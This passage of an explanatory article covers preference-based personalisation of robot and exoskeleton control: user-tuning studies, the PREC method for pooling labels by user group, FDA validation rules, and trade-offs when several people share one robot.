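A wearer can also search for a comfortable setting without answering any questions. In *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022) gave powered ankle exoskeletons and a touchscreen to 24 people, half of whom already knew about the technology. Touching a point on a blank grid changed the strength and timing of the push at the ankle. The researchers rearranged the grid between trials, so people had to find their setting again by feel (Exoskeleton Report, *Letting Exoskeleton Users Choose Their Own Settings, Dynamic Walking 2020*, 2022).

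Preferred strength ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-metres across participants. Repeated searches by the same person had an average standard deviation of only 1.7 newton-metres, so people clearly differed in how much help they wanted. The evidence that they differed in preferred timing is weaker, because timing ranged only from 54.1% to 59.2% of the walking cycle, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points for the same person.

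According to the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022), height and weight had no effect on these preferences, so engineers couldn't have used either to predict them. Newcomers also came to want a stronger push during the experiment.

Participants took 105 seconds on average to settle on a setting within a trial. But the university's later account, *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station*, says that people first spent a couple of hours finding out what was comfortable.

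That account describes a follow-up study by Lee, Shetty and colleagues (2023), *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons*, which returned to comparisons and used the earlier participants' data to choose which settings to compare. One program generated variations on settings those people had liked, and a neural network ranked them. The new wearer then compared the top-ranked variation with their previous choice. Fourteen people made 50 choices each to tune four settings, which stabilised after about 43 choices. Wearers preferred the final settings to random ones in 88% of comparisons.

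A good default setting might also beat random ones, so the 88% doesn't measure how much of the benefit came from personalisation. Comparing each wearer's final settings with those chosen by other wearers would help separate the effect of personalisation from that of a good default. Skip Innovations, a spin-off from Google's parent company Alphabet, has licensed the approach.

In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 11 people used a thumbstick to tune four timing settings on a hip exoskeleton. They took 10.9 minutes on average, and their preferred timings differed by up to 22.5% of a stride. Walking with these settings required 16.6% less energy than walking with the exoskeleton switched on but giving no push.

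Shifting any one timing by up to 8% of a stride did not significantly change energy use. Participants may have chosen for comfort instead, or stopped at the first setting that felt good enough. Each participant explored only about half the range that the group explored as a whole, and Schäfer and colleagues suggest guiding people through the options more systematically.

### Pooling labels from similar users

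Turning dials works for two or four settings, but nobody can adjust thousands of neural network weights by feel. PREC, the method that Kim and colleagues use to pool labels, learns one whole policy for each group of similar users:

1. The software trains a shared encoder on everyone's recorded robot behaviour, using a prediction task much like REED's, so wrong labels can't distort this step.
2. The company chooses the number of groups, and each group gets its own small reward model on top of the encoder.
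3. The software assigns each user to the group whose reward model best explains their labels.
4. Each reward model trains again, mostly on the labels of its own members. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat.
5. One policy per group learns from the existing recordings, using that group's reward.

Users label single clips good or bad instead of comparing two clips. If $\bar R$ is a clip's average reward per step, the predicted probability of a "good" label is $1/(1+e^{-\bar R})$. An average reward of 0 therefore means both labels are equally likely, which gives the reward an absolute level that comparisons can't provide.

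Suppose a user has labelled three clips and there are two groups:

| User's label | Chance of "good" in group 1 | Chance of "good" in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 40% |
| Bad | 30% | 60% |
| Good | 70% | 50% |

These three labels have a probability of $0.8\times0.7\times0.7\approx0.39$ under group 1 and $0.4\times0.4\times0.5=0.08$ under group 2. If the two groups were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the user belongs to group 1 is 83%, so the software assigns them to it.

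In the main experiments, 30 users gave 50 or 100 labels each, depending on the task. With 50 labels per user and three equal groups, each group's reward model has 500 labels from its members. On a simulated hopping robot, training a separate policy for each user did worse than PREC when users gave 10 to 50 labels each, but it produced the highest average satisfaction when they gave 500.

Pooling could spare each wearer of a robot several hours of walking. Tucker and colleagues' six-setting study fitted 36 trials into an hour. At that rate, 50 labels take 1.4 hours and 500 take 14 hours. At the 19 seconds per setting in the hip study, 50 labels take 16 minutes and 500 take 2.6 hours.

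### What the simulated users leave out

Exoskeletons are one intended use of PREC, but its experiments used the standard simulated walkers and runners, with programs as the users. Each program had its own weights for three measures, such as energy efficiency, stability and a regular gait, and labeled a clip good if the weighted score was above 0.5 out of 1.

When PREC sorted these users into five groups, it scored 0.54 on a measure of how clearly the groups differ (the maximum is 1), while the best alternative scored 0.27. With two groups, the scores were almost the same, at 0.64 and 0.62. PREC also generally satisfied users better than a single shared policy or separate policies did, even when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels.

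However, all the simulated users were equally strict. Two real people may want the same gait, but one may call most clips good and the other may call most bad. PREC could then put them in different groups because their standards differ. Asking users to compare clips would largely avoid this problem.

The table shows how satisfied the users were with their group's policy, scored the same way as the clips. The figures are averages over versions with two, three and five groups.

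| Simulated robot | All users | Least satisfied 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Hopper | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Walker | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Ant | 0.47 | 0.17 |

On Ant, even the average is below 0.5, the minimum for a user to call a clip good. PREC can therefore outperform the alternatives and still give many users a robot they dislike.

### What the regulator asks for

Having only a few policies also eases the validation burden that Kim and colleagues point to. US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records support their account of the rules. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists the powered exoskeleton as a class II prescription device. Innolitics' *K232077* (2023), an entry for a Wandercraft exoskeleton, reproduces one of the special controls: "appropriate software verification, validation, and hazard analysis must be performed". The agency's 2015 order, *Medical Devices;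 Physical Medicine Devices; Classification of the Powered Exoskeleton*, includes clinical testing among the measures against malfunctions and user error.

The definition covers devices worn over paralysed or weakened legs for medical purposes, so the argument doesn't apply directly to a household robot arm or to an exoskeleton that helps a healthy person walk further.

It is less clear whether every personalised policy needs its own validation. Another FDA guidance document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers how manufacturers can get planned software changes authorised in advance. Healthcare Dive reports that manufacturers should state whether the changes will be the same on every device or differ between patients. The FDA evidently expects some devices to differ, provided the manufacturer can specify and validate the changes.

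This probably favours the simpler exoskeleton methods. A manufacturer can test the limits of four settings, or check every gait in a library, and then let each wearer choose among them. It is much harder to predict what a neural network trained on one person's labels will do. PREC's argument is therefore strongest for learned policies, since a company could test five of them thoroughly but not five thousand.

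A small set of tested policies would also help when preferences change. If a wearer starts to want more support, as the newcomers in Ingraham and colleagues' study did, the software could use a few new labels to move them to another group without training or validating a new policy. Kim and colleagues didn't test this. They evaluated the policies on the same 30 users whose labels had trained the rewards.

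### One policy for every customer

Feedback that has little to do with personal taste can be enough to train commercial robots that handle objects. *π*0.6* (2025) describes Physical Intelligence's successor to π0.5, the model that Torne and colleagues started from. The new model learns long tasks from demonstrations, people's corrections and its own practice, with labels that record whether an attempt succeeded.

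A separate network, the value function, estimates how well an attempt is going. The software uses it to mark each action as better or worse than expected, and the policy receives this mark as an extra input during training. After training, setting this input to "better" steers the robot towards behaviour that tends to work. Freeform Preference Learning steers a policy in a similar way, but its separate scores let the user choose between qualities, which a single mark doesn't allow.

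Most customers agree on what counts as success, so a company can collect success labels from any site and use them to improve one policy for everyone. But these labels can't teach the robot how each customer likes a shirt folded. Corrections might, although a shared policy trained on them would learn a mixture of the habits of the people who made them.

### Unusual users and shared robots

A person with rare preferences gains little from grouping unless the company creates enough groups. PREC also makes very small groups less distinctive, because it gives every user outside a group 5% of a member's weight to keep the reward model from fitting a few labels too closely. If one of 30 users is alone in a group, the other 29 have a combined weight of $29\times0.05=1.45$, compared with 1 for the member, so they influence the group's reward more than the member does.

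Kim and colleagues check the average score of the least satisfied 30% of users, but with 30 users that group is nine people, and the average can hide one who is poorly served. If eight of them score 0.6 and one scores 0.1, the average is still 0.54. On the hopping robot, a single shared policy served this group as well or nearly as well as any other method when labels were scarce. It did much worse as the number of labels per user rose from 100 to 500.

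Separate policies can serve people who take turns with a robot. Exoskeleton Report compares this to a car that remembers each driver's seat position. But a household arm that works while several people are in the kitchen can follow only one policy at a time, so somebody has to decide how to weigh their preferences. Kim and colleagues' three measures of satisfaction show how much this decision matters. Suppose three people share an arm, and a company can give it a fast policy or a gentle one:

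| | Fast policy | Gentle policy |
|---|---|---|
| First person's satisfaction | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Second person's satisfaction | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Third person's satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Geometric mean | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Least satisfied person | 0.30 | 0.65 |

The fast policy has the best average score. The gentle policy has the best geometric mean, which penalises unequal results, and the best score for the least satisfied person. More labels would make the table more accurate, but the company or household would still have to choose which measure to use.
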